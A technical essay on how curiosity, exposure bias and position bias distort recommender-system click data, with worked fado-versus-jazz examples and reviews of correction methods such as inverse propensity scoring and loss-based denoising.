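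### Bursts, seasons and age

How much people explore also varies from week to week. In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (2022), Mok, Way and colleagues studied 100,000 paying American listeners and over eight billion plays from 2016 to 2019, excluding plays shorter than 30 seconds. They defined discovery as a listener's first recorded play of a track, and turnover as the share of a week's plays that went to tracks the listener hadn't played the week before. Turnover therefore includes old favourites that a listener has returned to.

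Discoveries came in bursts. For each listener, Mok and colleagues measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of weekly discovery rates, before and after shuffling the order of the tracks in the listener's history. The typical gap was 13 percentage points for the youngest group (aged 18 to 24), compared with 9 after shuffling, and 22 for the oldest (aged 55 to 64), compared with 14 after shuffling. Only 12 percent of listeners had a smaller gap in their real history than in their shuffled one. Weeks with many discoveries also tended to follow one another, so bursts could last longer than a week.

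Some of the variation is seasonal. Discoveries of older music peaked around the December holidays, most strongly among older listeners. Turnover rose before Christmas, dipped in Christmas week as people stayed with their seasonal music, and rose again when they dropped it. A first play is not always a way to learn about a song. Someone who streams a carol for the first time in December has probably known it since childhood and has little to learn from playing it.

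The same problem affects the differences between age groups. First plays made up 16 percent of all plays among the youngest listeners and 26 percent among the oldest, which seems to contradict the common idea that musical curiosity fades with age. But the gap closed for tracks released from 2014 onwards. Older listeners were playing more old music for the first time on Spotify, and some of it may have been music they owned on vinyl or cassette decades earlier. The log would still count those as first plays because it doesn't include what people heard before they joined.

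Broad taste was also a weak sign of an exploratory listener. Mok and colleagues measured diversity by how far apart a listener's tracks were on a map that places tracks close together if people often put them in the same playlists. Diversity had a correlation of only 0.19 with the rate of discovery over the four years, so one accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the other. Younger listeners explored less but ended the period with more diverse listening, and listeners over 45 had the least diverse listening. If a service treated variety of genres as a sign of curiosity and discounted first plays accordingly, it would discount them most for people who explore relatively little.

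Mok and colleagues distinguished music that listeners or other users had selected from sessions in which Spotify chose the next song. This somewhat reduces the risk of mistaking a recommendation for curiosity. The risk matters because discoveries from newer, automatically chosen music stayed steady while discoveries through listeners' own selections became a smaller share of listening over the first two years. The distinction does not separate a wish to learn from boredom or the influence of a friend's playlist. New releases also change what is available every week, so a burst of discoveries could follow a good month for new albums.

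Even so, the variation is large enough that a single correction will not work for every user and date. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener makes five first plays in each of four quiet weeks, with a bonus of 0.2 per track, and then 40 in an exploratory week, with a bonus of 1. The average bonus across all 60 first plays is 0.73. Subtracting 0.73 from every estimate gets the average right, but it leaves the quiet-week tracks 0.53 too low and the exploratory-week tracks 0.27 too high, so the service will favour whatever the listener tried in the exploratory week. A busy week need not mean a larger bonus per track, but a correction that ignores timing will be wrong whenever it does. A correction that ignores age would also miss that younger listeners turn discoveries into favourites sooner.

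### A bonus that changes sign

Individual differences can also hide the bonus in a group average. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, found that people in a bandit task ranged from uncertainty seekers to uncertainty avoiders. If half of a service's users have a bonus of 1 for a new track and half have a penalty of 1, the average is zero, so a service that corrects by the average will change nothing and its estimate will be wrong by 1 for every user.

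The same person can also switch between approaching and avoiding uncertainty, as participants did in the card-table experiment in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* when both tables on offer were largely unknown. The experiment provides unusually clean evidence about learning. Participants had no immediate reward to pursue, since only correct answers in the later test earned money. The computer offered the tables in random pairs, which removes any effect of promotion or availability. A wish for variety is also unlikely to explain the choices, since participants tended to return to the table they had just chosen.

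For a recommender, this means the bonus on a track may depend on what appears next to it. Suppose a listener expects 2.5 from fado and 2.5 from pansori, a Korean form of sung storytelling, with an uncertainty of 1 about the fado and 1.2 about the pansori. Beside familiar jazz, the fado gains a bonus, and its index is 3.5 if κ is 1. Beside the pansori, κ may fall to −1 because so much is unknown, giving the fado an index of 1.5 and the pansori 1.3. The listener now tends to choose the fado because they are less uncertain about it, and the service infers that they like it more. The listener's plays of the fado therefore overstate its expected value when it appears beside jazz and understate it when it appears beside pansori.

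Counting past plays would not show how much uncertainty remains. The experiment compared three rules for choosing a table: the one whose next card should teach the most, the one with the greatest remaining uncertainty, and the one with the fewest cards seen so far. Uncertainty predicted choices best. The card count predicted them in the wrong direction, because people kept returning to tables that were hard to learn and so had seen more cards from the tables they were still unsure about. Similarly, a listener may play a difficult album six times because they have not yet decided whether they like it, and a service that counts plays will treat it as a favourite.

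## What correcting for exposure fixes and what it leaves

Recommenders mostly show what people already click on, so a log contains many chances to click familiar items and few to click new ones. Exposure bias is the error that comes from treating such a log as if every user had seen every item. It lowers estimates of preference for new items, whereas curiosity usually raises them.

The standard correction splits the probability of a click into two factors. For user *u* and item *i*,

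$$P(\text{click}_{ui}) = \theta_{ui}\,\gamma_{ui}$$

Here θ (theta) is the exposure propensity and γ (gamma) is the probability that a user who has seen the item clicks on it. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) used this model to build a correction for recommenders and proved that two methods then in use were biased. Weighted matrix factorisation gave every click the same extra weight, however likely the user was to have seen the item. Exposure matrix factorisation gave more weight to user–item pairs with a high chance of exposure, so it learned mainly from popular items and predicted rare ones poorly.

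In an invented example, a service with 1,000 users shows a familiar jazz album to 80 percent of them, and 20 percent of those who see it click. It shows a new fado album to 10 percent, and 30 percent of those click. The jazz album gets 160 clicks and the fado album gets 30. Judged by raw clicks, the jazz album looks more than five times as appealing, even though people who saw the fado album were more likely to click.

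### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

Inverse propensity scoring gives each click a weight of one over its exposure propensity. With *Y* equal to 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the estimate for item *i* over *N* users is

$$\hat\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{Y_{ui}}{\theta_{ui}}$$

The estimate is unbiased because the expected value of *Y* is θγ, and dividing by θ leaves γ. In the example, each click on the fado counts as 10 and each click on the jazz as 1.25. The corrected totals are 300 and 200, so the corrected rates are 0.30 and 0.20, the same rates at which people clicked once they had seen each album.

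A service that trains a model this way also has to adjust how it counts the users who did not click, since most of them never saw the fado album. Saito and colleagues' method counts each click on the album as ten positive examples and minus nine negative ones. The 30 clicks therefore become 300 positives and remove 270 of the 970 negatives, leaving 700. This is the split expected if all 1,000 users had seen the album.

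The weakness is that a few clicks can carry enormous weight. For a single item with the same propensity for everyone, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\theta}-\gamma\right)$$

This gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 for the jazz and 0.054 for the fado. If the service had shown the fado to only 1 percent of users, the standard deviation would have been 0.17, and one extra click would have raised the estimate by 0.10. Newly released items tend to start with low exposure, so the correction is least reliable where it matters most. Saito and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation based on film ratings. Their weighted model beat an unweighted one at every level of exposure bias they tried, but its advantage was small when exposure was most uneven.

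One remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some floor to that floor. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. With a floor of 0.2, a fado click counts as 5 instead of 10, so the standard deviation halves, but the estimate falls to 0.15.

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. Writing *O* as 1 if the user saw the item and 0 if not, the self-normalised estimate is

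$$\hat\gamma_i^{\,\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_u Y_{ui}/\theta_{ui}}{\sum_u O_{ui}/\theta_{ui}}$$

If chance led the service to show the fado to 120 people instead of 100, and 36 of them clicked, the ordinary estimate would be 0.36. The self-normalised estimate would still be 0.30, because the extra viewers also count in its denominator. The method requires a record of who saw what. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) uses it to estimate how well a whole recommendation policy would perform. In simulated data with 1,000 users, 200 items and five displays per user, self-normalising narrowed the spread of the estimates but introduced a small bias. It cannot supply missing evidence, and the estimates got worse when the simulated exposure covered the catalogue poorly.

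### Two errors in opposite directions

The corrected rates put the fado ahead, but they measure how often people click on an item when they see it. Suppose that everyone who clicks on the jazz knows and values it, while only 12 of the 30 people who click on the fado would value it once they knew it, so that the other 18 clicks are false positives.

| | Familiar jazz | New fado |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see the album | 800 | 100 |
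| Clicks | 160 | 30 |
| Clicks per viewer, after correcting for exposure | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Clicks with lasting value, per viewer | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The raw counts rank the albums correctly, but correcting for exposure reverses their order. In the raw counts, low exposure reduced the fado album's count by more than curiosity increased it. The correction removes the exposure error but not the curiosity error, so the corrected count overstates preference for the fado album.

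The two errors would have cancelled exactly if the service had shown the fado to 32 percent of users. The fado would then have received 96 clicks, and the ratio of 96 to 160 equals the ratio of 0.12 to 0.20. A service has no particular reason to choose that level of exposure. Below it, raw counts understate preference for the fado relative to the jazz, and above it they overstate it.

Correcting only for curiosity can also turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Suppose the service shows a different new album to 30 percent of users, 60 percent of those viewers click, and 25 percent of viewers would go on valuing it. The album gets 180 clicks against 160 for the jazz, so the raw ranking is again correct. If the service discards the clicks that did not last but ignores exposure, the new album drops to 75 and falls behind. Correcting for both gives the new album 0.25 and the jazz 0.20, which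 restores the right order.

These opposing errors can also make a technical adjustment look better than it is. Clipping the fado album's propensity at 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.12, which equals its lasting rate. The match is a coincidence, because the floor has nothing to do with curiosity. If the service later shows the album to a quarter of its users, the clipping no longer has any effect and the estimate returns to 0.30. Similarly, if users become less satisfied after a service introduces an exposure correction, that does not prove that its propensities were wrong.

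The correction does not remove the effect of curiosity because γ depends on everything that leads a viewer to click, including the information bonus. The listener in the earlier example chose the fado 73 percent of the time when the service offered it beside jazz, despite expecting to like it less. If the service offers that choice on a tenth of visits, the listener picks the fado on 7.3 percent of all visits. Weighting recovers the 73 percent rate, but without the bonus the listener would choose the fado only 27 percent of the time.

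### Missing clicks and added clicks

Search engines have a similar problem with trust. People are more likely to click on a poor result if it is near the top of the page, as some of the Cornell students in the eye-tracking study did. In Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, the probability of a click at rank *k* is

$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha_k\, r + \beta_k$$

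Here *r* is the probability that the result is relevant, α reflects how much more often people click relevant results than irrelevant ones at that rank, and β is how often they would click an irrelevant result there. (This β is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model.) Both α and β include the chance that the user looks at that rank.

Inverse propensity scoring can only multiply clicks by a weight. An irrelevant result still gets clicks at rate β, and no positive weight will bring that down to zero. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that when trust varies by rank, no weights chosen without knowing the results' relevance can guarantee a correct ranking. They instead subtract β from the click rate before dividing by α. In their experiments, which simulated clicks on real search data, this came closer to the best possible ranking than weighting alone.

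The same calculation would work for the fado if the service knew how often people click out of curiosity. Among the 100 viewers, 12 would value the album, and all 12 click. Of the other 88, 18 (20.5 percent) click out of curiosity. Subtracting 0.205 from the corrected rate of 0.30 and dividing by 0.795 gives 0.12.

The 20.5 percent is much harder to estimate than its equivalent for a search page. Trust depends on the rank, so a search engine can estimate one β for the top position from clicks on thousands of different results. Curiosity depends on the user and on how unfamiliar the item is to them, and the evidence about bursts of discovery suggests it also varies from week to week.

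### Where the propensities come from

So far we have assumed that the propensities are known exactly. The surest way to know them is to randomise. If the service shows the fado to a random tenth of its users, the propensity is 0.1 by design, and the people who see it are, on average, no more adventurous than anyone else. The drawback is that the service has to show people things they may not want.

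An easier option is to use the randomness already in a recommender. If the system picks albums with unequal probabilities, it can record an album's probability of being shown each time it displays one. This fails for a system that always shows the same list to the same user, because every item's probability is either one or zero, and weighting cannot help with items the user had no chance of seeing.

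Without such records, researchers often estimate propensities from popularity. Saito and colleagues used

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(\frac{\text{clicks on } i}{\text{clicks on the most popular item}}\right)^{\eta}$$

with η (eta) set to 0.5. If the jazz is the most popular album in the example, this gives propensities of 1 for the jazz and 0.43 for the fado, instead of 0.8 and 0.1. The corrected rates come out at 0.16 and 0.07, which restores the right order by luck. Many studies set η to 1, which has a stranger result. The service then divides each item's clicks by a number proportional to those same clicks, so every item in the catalogue ends up with the same total weight. The model can still learn from which users clicked on what, but it has lost the evidence about which items people like more overall.

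It is hard to tell whether an item has few clicks because few people saw it or because few people like it. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) makes this point about moderately popular items. Curiosity makes the problem harder, because curious clicks on a new item make it look as if more people had seen it.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* that popularity usually understates the exposure of rarely clicked items. One reason they give is that users explore, so they come across items that popularity alone would not predict. Understated exposure makes the weights too large. If the service estimated that 5 percent of users had seen the fado when 10 percent had, its corrected rate would be 0.60 instead of 0.30. For a new item, this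 error adds to novelty inflation.

In one set of tests, plain weighting did considerably worse than no correction on two of six datasets. The measure was recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. With a simple matrix factorisation model, weighting lowered recall from 0.175 to 0.135 on film data from MovieLens and from 0.139 to 0.100 on data from Netflix. Clipping raised it to 0.164 and 0.136, still below the uncorrected results. Blending each propensity with the average propensity, and phasing in the correction during training, raised recall to 0.198 and 0.165.

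That is good evidence that smoother propensities correct better for exposure, but it isn't evidence about lasting value, because the held-out items came from the same kind of log as the training data. Zhu and colleagues selected them so that rare items appeared about as often as popular ones. This penalises a model for just recommending popular items, but a model that perfectly predicted who would click on a rare item out of curiosity would still score very well.

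Saito and colleagues' main test on real data came closer to measuring liking. It used song ratings from Yahoo, counted four or more stars out of five as positive, and tested on randomly selected songs. The weighted method scored 20.4 percent higher than exposure matrix factorisation on a standard measure of the quality of the top five recommendations. But people presumably rate most songs after hearing them, so this test involved few of the first clicks that people make hoping to like an item, which are what make new items hard to judge.

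Estimated propensities are also wrong when something the service cannot observe affects both what people see and what they click on. *PUID* (Li, 2026) gives a user's salary as an example of such a hidden factor. An exploratory mood is another plausible one. Suppose half of the 1,000 users are in that mood and browse new albums, so 18 percent of them see the fado album and 32 percent of those click. Of the other 500, only 2 percent see it and 12 percent of those click. In total, 100 people see the album and 30 click, as before. A service that knows only the average propensity still estimates a click rate of 30 percent, but if everyone had seen the album, 22 percent would have clicked.

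A doubly robust estimator does not solve this problem. It predicts the missing outcomes with one model and corrects that model's errors with propensity weights, so it normally works if either the predictions or the weights are right. Li notes that a hidden factor can bias it even when the outcome and propensity models both make the best possible use of the observed data. Li's method estimates how far each propensity might be off and trains the recommender to do well in the worst case within that range. Showing the fado to a random tenth of users would recover the 22 percent directly, but some of those clicks would still come from curiosity.

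Some corrections do not use propensities. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, uses each item's features to predict where a past system ranked it, then adds the part of the rank that those features do not explain to the click model as a control. This is useful for a service that has no randomised data, but it controls only for where the system placed the item. Someone who clicks on an unfamiliar album to find out what it sounds like would do so at any rank.

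### Learning appeal and position together

Many companies train one model to estimate both factors at once. A two-tower model adds the outputs of two neural networks and converts the sum into a click probability. The relevance tower uses the features of the item, and the bias tower uses circumstances such as the item's position on the page. After training, the company ranks items with the relevance tower alone, in the hope that the bias tower has captured the effect of position.

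These models often get worse when they learn from clicks on a better ranking. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) traces this partly to data that cannot separate the two towers' contributions. Suppose the jazz album always appears first and gets clicks half the time, while the fado album always appears second and gets them 27 percent of the time. The difference is 1 in the units that the towers add. Position may explain all of it, with the albums equally appealing, or position may have no effect and the jazz album may be more appealing by 1. Every split in between also fits the data, and more data from the same ranking would not help.

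If the service sometimes swaps the albums, it can measure how the fado album performs in first place. Hager and colleagues show that it does not need to try every item in every position, as long as a chain of shared items links all the positions. For example, one album might appear in both first and second place, and another in both second and third. Even without swaps, the model can approximately separate the effects of position and relevance if albums with nearly the same features appear in different positions and the relevance tower cannot assign them very different values. However, the more features the model uses, the fewer albums will be nearly identical.

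In a test with a million simulated search sessions, a model with a separate value for every query–document pair failed to recover the effect of position from a fixed ranking, but succeeded once some sessions had a random order. Models that used shared features succeeded even with the fixed ranking, as long as the models had the right form.

When the model had the wrong form, the ranking that produced the data made its errors worse. In one test, the past ranking used 136 features and the new model could use only the first 100. The new model then attributed some of the effect of the missing features to position. Weighting each example by the inverse of the probability that its document would appear at that rank reduced the extra error when the past ranking was partly random. The weighting had no effect when the ranking was fixed, and it never removed the error that came from the model itself.

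Curiosity is one such missing feature unless the model has an input for familiarity. If a service reserves its third slot for albums that are new to the user, the bias tower may learn that the third slot attracts extra clicks. This would remove some of the novelty inflation from the new albums, but the service would then underrate any familiar album it later put in that slot.

A natural improvement would be to give the bias tower an input for whether the user has tried the item before. The conditions that Hager and colleagues derived suggest that this could work only if the same album, or very similar ones, appeared both to people who know it and to people who do not. Nobody knows a newly released album yet, so it fails this condition, as does a document that only ever appears in one position, though similar older albums might help. The log contains both groups for older albums, but the people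 who know an album well are mostly people who liked it. The difference between the groups would therefore combine the effect of curiosity with a difference in taste.

Each additional input also makes the data requirements harder to meet. Hager and colleagues calculate that five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations, which shared or similar items must link. Adding familiarity, even as a simple yes or no, would double that to 60.

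### Competition between displayed items

Even a perfectly measured propensity doesn't account for what else was on the page. When the fado appears beside the jazz from the earlier example, the listener picks it 73 percent of the time. When it appears beside a favourite album worth 4 to the listener, the same formula gives 27 percent. The listener sees the fado in both cases, so inverse propensity scoring gives each click the same weight, and the estimate depends on which other items the service displayed.

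Discrete-choice models deal with this by using the whole set of displayed options. The best-known example is the Boltzmann choice model, which adds a random disturbance to each option's value. Its estimate of the fado's value is 3.5 whether the inputs are the 73 percent and the rival's value of 3 or the 27 percent and the rival's value of 4.

The preferences inferred from users' choices depend on the assumed distribution of the random disturbances in those choices. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) illustrates this with two models that agree about a pair of items, giving the better one 88.1 percent of choices and the worse one 11.9 percent. When a third item of intermediate value is added and takes 24.5 percent, the Boltzmann model reduces the first two shares in proportion, to 66.5 and 9.0 percent. The exponomial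 model takes proportionally more from the worse item, leaving 70.2 and 5.3 percent. A service that assumes the wrong pattern will misread the choices of people who had several good options.

Their own method learns both the users' preferences and the shape of the disturbances from the data. They tested it on 500 simulated users who made up to 500 choices each from sets of four items. To measure the effect of competition, they showed 25 selected items either only beside the most popular fifth of items or only beside the least popular fifth. A model unaffected by competition would rank the 25 items the same way in both cases.

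When the simulated users followed the exponomial pattern, the Boltzmann model's ranking of these items shifted by 6.4 places on average, compared with 1.6 for the learned model. When the users followed the Boltzmann pattern, the shifts were 1.3 places for the Boltzmann model and almost zero for the learned model. Showing some items nearly twice as often as usual moved the ranking by less than one place under every model. In these simulations, the choice of rivals affected the ranking more than the number of showings did, provided that the model took the displayed options into account.

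Krause and Oosterhuis have not yet tested the method on real choices, and it needs a record of everything that was on the page. It also assumes that the disturbances for all items come from the same distribution. Users who explore by Thompson sampling break that assumption, because their choices are noisier for new items than for familiar ones. A choice model also doesn't remove an information bonus, so its estimate of 3.5 for the fado is still one unit higher than the value the listener expects from the music.

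## Using what happens after the click to correct the signal

In the fado album example, 30 of the 100 people who saw the album clicked on it, but only 12 of those 30 would go on to value it. The service cannot tell those 12 from the other 18 when they click, but it can record what all 30 do next.

Suppose 80 percent of the clickers who would value the album play it to the end, and 30 percent of the others do too. About 15 people then finish it, and about 10 of them would value it. The chance that a clicker values the album is 64 percent if they finish it and 16 percent if they stop early, compared with 40 percent based on the click alone. Finishing is a far better signal than the click, but a service that counted every finished album as liked would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

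### Dwell time, completion and purchase

Dwell time, or how long the user stays with an item, mainly helps to catch accidental clicks and misleading titles, because people who have made a mistake usually leave quickly. In one test, *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) treated any click on a news article that led to less than ten seconds of reading as a false positive. Removing those clicks from the training data raised recall among the top 20 recommendations from 0.308 to 0.404. The test data also left out the short visits, so the result shows that a model predicts visits of at least ten seconds better if it learns only from such visits. It does not show whether those readers were glad to have read the article.

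Thirty seconds is all of a short clip but almost none of a film, so many services instead measure completion, the share of the item that the user played. Completion has the opposite fault of favouring short items, which take little patience to finish.

Both measures are harder to interpret for a new item because people need time to decide whether they like it. A listener may play an unfamiliar fado track for two minutes while making up their mind, and leave a favourite jazz track after ten seconds because they want to hear a different favourite. The longer play reflects more curiosity, and the service learns almost nothing from the early skip about a track the listener has already played forty times.

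A purchase costs money, which discourages people from buying out of curiosity. But a first purchase is still a trial, because for many products buying is the only way to find out whether you like them. Wang and colleagues point out that many purchases end in negative reviews. In their data on book purchases, removing purchases rated below three out of five raised recall from 0.0265 to 0.0293.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which the company asked randomly chosen viewers how well the short video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers confirmed 48.3 percent of the matches predicted by the company's earlier rules for inferring interest. The rules found 45.4 percent of the real matches and classified 59.5 percent of all videos correctly. These figures imply that about 39 percent of the surveyed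 videos were matches, so the rules' predictions were right only about nine percentage points more often than random picks would have been.

A model trained on the survey answers reached a precision of 63.2 percent, so more than a third of its predicted matches were wrong. Its inputs included the main ranking system's predictions of viewers' behaviour, so the behaviour probably contained more evidence of interest than the old rules had extracted.

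### What a skip of a new item can mean

People skip items they dislike, but they may also skip because they are temporarily uninterested, tired of that kind of content, or in a situation it doesn't suit. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) list these other reasons in *GISTBench*, a test of how well language models infer interests from viewing histories. They add that someone who skips several cooking videos may still be interested in cooking if they engage strongly with other videos about food.

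A user may also judge a new item too hastily. Someone who skips a familiar jazz track knows what they are skipping, and the service can weigh the skip against dozens of earlier plays. If the same person skips a fado track, that skip may be the service's only evidence of whether they like fado, and they may have heard only three seconds of tuning up on the way to work.

Suppose the service estimates a 40 percent chance that the listener would value fado. Suppose also that people who would value it skip the first track half the time, because of haste or bad timing, and that others skip it 90 percent of the time. One skip should then lower the estimate to 27 percent, which justifies offering fado less often but hardly justifies stopping.

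The timing of a skip helps a little in judging whether a viewer liked a video. Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploiting Fine-Grained Skip Behaviors for Micro-Video Recommendation*, found that most skips in two short-video datasets came within the first five seconds. They treated these as negative and later skips as weakly positive, because the viewer had chosen to keep watching. A recommender trained this way beat three earlier methods on both datasets. With a new item, though, a viewer who skips after twenty seconds could equally have needed that long to decide they did not want the video.

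Skips also depend heavily on the listener. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) used Spotify data and found that features of users' behaviour helped a model predict skips more than any other features. A skip by someone who skips nine tracks out of ten is therefore much weaker evidence about the track than a skip by someone who rarely skips.

### Clicking in order to decide

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed users about clicks of this sort. They ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers and, after excluding people who were unaware of recommender systems, had 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first survey, 94 percent of respondents had at some point been unsure whether a recommended item interested them and had needed more time or information to decide. When a product did interest them, 68 percent clicked through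 to its details to learn more. Zou and colleagues conclude that a click is a way to start learning about an item and does not always mean interest.

They use "tolerance" for cases where a user is curious about an item at first, spends time on it and ends up not wanting it. In the surveys, 59 percent said this left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted time, and 70 percent said they would eventually leave a platform where it kept happening.

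The survey evidence is good support for the claim that people click in order to decide, which few would dispute, but weaker support for what follows from it. Developers may browse differently from other people, and some of the yes-or-no questions were leading. One asked whether clicking on a product and then doing nothing further implied that "you are not truly interested", and 90 percent agreed, although a shopper may look at a sofa in March and buy it in May.

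Zou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in logs from Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. Taobao users with more clicks that led to nothing in one week were more likely to click less the next week. This comparison has a serious problem, because people who happened to click a lot in the first week would tend to click less in the second, regardless of what their clicks meant. The Kuaishou comparison suffers less from this problem because it used the share of each video watched rather than a count of clicks, and it found a result in the same direction.

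The field test is more informative. On a Chinese video service, Zou and colleagues relabeled clicks in the training data when the user watched a smaller share of the video than their average. Two groups of 80,000 users received recommendations from a model that counted these clicks as negatives. For two more groups, the model counted them as weak positives and gave them less weight the further the viewing fell below the user's average. Each test ran for seven days.

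| How the model treated a short view | Average change in next-day return rate | Average change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Negative, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak positive, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak positive, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

All four groups returned more often, which suggests a real effect, but the daily figures varied so much that its size is uncertain. In the group with the smallest gain, the daily change ranged from −1.82 percent to +2.70 percent. The results also do not show which of the two treatments is better. Time spent fell in three of the groups, which fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that users were wasting less of it, but visits would also be shorter if the service had become duller.

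The rule would correct much of the novelty inflation if the 18 people who clicked on the fado album and did not value it mostly left early, because it would relabel their clicks. But the threshold is each user's own average, so some views must fall below it even for a user who enjoys everything. Many of these are likely to be views of new items, because people stop sooner when they are only sampling. The rule would then count a listener's first short play of fado as a dislike, even if that listener is one of those whose interest rises over repeated plays.

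### Treating surprising clicks as errors

Many logs contain only clicks. For these, Wang and colleagues proposed using the model's training errors to decide which clicks to trust. A recommender typically learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when its prediction is far from what happened. For a click predicted with probability ŷ, the usual loss is −ln ŷ. If the predicted probability was 90 percent for a jazz click and 5 percent for a fado click, the losses are 0.11 and 3.0.

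Wang and colleagues noticed that early in training, clicks that led to short visits had larger losses than other clicks. The difference later disappeared because a flexible model eventually memorises both kinds of click. They proposed two losses that use this early difference. The truncated loss discards the clicks with the largest losses, and the share it discards rises gradually from zero to a fixed limit. The reweighted loss keeps every click but gives less weight to those with a low ŷ. One version sets the weight to ŷ raised to a small power. With a power of 0.2, the jazz click has a weight of 0.98 and the fado click 0.55.

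Reducing a click's weight because its loss is large treats a new taste the same as a mistake. Suppose two jazz listeners with the same history click a fado track, and one pressed it by accident while the other loved it. The model gave both clicks a probability of 5 percent, so both have a loss of 3.0 and lose the same weight. A large loss shows that the click was unlike the person's past, which is true of every first click in a new genre.

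Down-weighting surprising clicks also slows the model's learning, so similar clicks stay surprising for longer. If the model discards the first fado click, it will predict fado poorly again and treat the second click as equally suspect. The model will usually learn the preference eventually if the service keeps offering fado and the person keeps choosing it.

Wang and colleagues assume that false positives are a minority of the data, since otherwise the data would be unsuitable for training a recommender. This assumption is reasonable for a whole log, but 18 of the 30 first clicks on the fado album were false positives, and the loss does not separate them from the other 12.

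Items that few people have seen face an additional problem, because the model has little data on them and predicts even genuine interest in them badly. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example. In a simple model trained on Yelp reviews, losses early in training for well-liked but rarely reviewed places overlapped with those for noisy interactions. The paper also found that the benefit of discarding surprising interactions depended on the model. On Amazon book data, the truncated loss raised recall among the top 50 recommendations from 0.122 to 0.129 with the same simple model, but cut it from 0.177 to 0.135 with LightGCN, which passes information between users and items along a graph of their interactions.

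One refinement compares the loss on each click only with the losses on the same user's other clicks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, added 30 percent artificial noise to a news dataset and found that 19.6 percent of normal interactions had losses in the range where normal and noisy ones overlapped. When losses were compared within each user's history, only 4.3 percent did. This method is fairer to adventurous people, whose clicks the model tends to predict poorly and would otherwise give less weight. It doesn't help the settled jazz listener, whose one fado click stands out even more against a uniform history.

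Another refinement puts new items at a further disadvantage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, also rank users and items by their average loss, and multiply each interaction's weight by reliability scores for its user and item. This can catch clickbait, which attracts unwanted clicks from all sorts of people. But a good album that the model has barely learned about will also have a high average loss, so every click on it will count for less.

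### Clicks that are out of character

A service can compare the item's description with what the user usually chooses instead of relying on the loss. SAID, a method from February 2026, does this with text. In *Semantics-Aware Denoising*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reader of technology articles who suddenly clicks on a fashion item. They consider this click more likely to be noise than genuine interest.

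SAID joins the titles of the user's ten most recent items into a profile, and a language model turns the profile and the clicked item's description into vectors. The similarity *s* between the two vectors sets the weight of the click:

$$\text{weight} = 0.4 + 0.6\,\sigma\big(5(s-\mu)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function and μ is the average similarity over the whole training set. If μ is 0.5 and a jazz listener's profile has a similarity of 0.7 to another jazz track and 0.2 to a fado track, a click on the jazz track has a weight of 0.84 and a click on the fado track has a weight of 0.51. If the listener then chooses ten fado tracks in a row, the profile will consist entirely of fado, and a jazz click will look out of character.

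The 0.4 is a floor. Yang and colleagues included it because an unusual click may be genuine exploration or the start of a new interest. Performance fell when they removed the floor, which they attribute to losing valid exploratory clicks. With the floor at its best value, SAID raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.795 on film data and from 0.716 to 0.731 on book data. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive item above a random negative one.

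That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The data were ratings and reviews converted into positive interactions, and none were marked as exploratory or not. Removing the floor also reduces the weight of every other low-similarity interaction, including a regular choice by someone with wide tastes. The result does show that interactions unlike a person's recent history still help to predict what that person will choose next.

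*ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, classifying curiosity-driven clicks as noise along with accidental clicks and those caused by captions, popularity or position. Because real logs do not label noise, it uses language models to simulate users who make such clicks, trains a classifier on the simulated clicks and removes the real interactions that the classifier flags. For the fado album, a perfect detector of curiosity might remove all 30 clicks, including those of the 12 people who discovered that they liked it. Someone who clicks out of curiosity may still come to value the item, and an estimate of lasting value depends on whether they do.

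### Correcting the label of a newly released video

SAID, ANCHOR and the loss-based methods either give a doubtful click less weight or remove it. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DIF, which keeps the click and adjusts its label to a value between 0 and 1. DIF is designed for videos that were released within the past 24 hours and have fewer than 50,000 views, and Kuaishou has deployed it in its app.

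They give two reasons to distrust the feedback on new videos. The top tenth of the company's clickbait scores contained 37.7 percent more new videos than the bottom tenth, so curiosity about a cover or title may have prompted many of the clicks. In a million user sessions, new videos' share of the last three positions was also 28.3 percent higher than their share of the first three, so users may have missed some of them. These figures show that there are more opportunities for error in both clicks and skips on new videos, but they do not measure how many were wrong.

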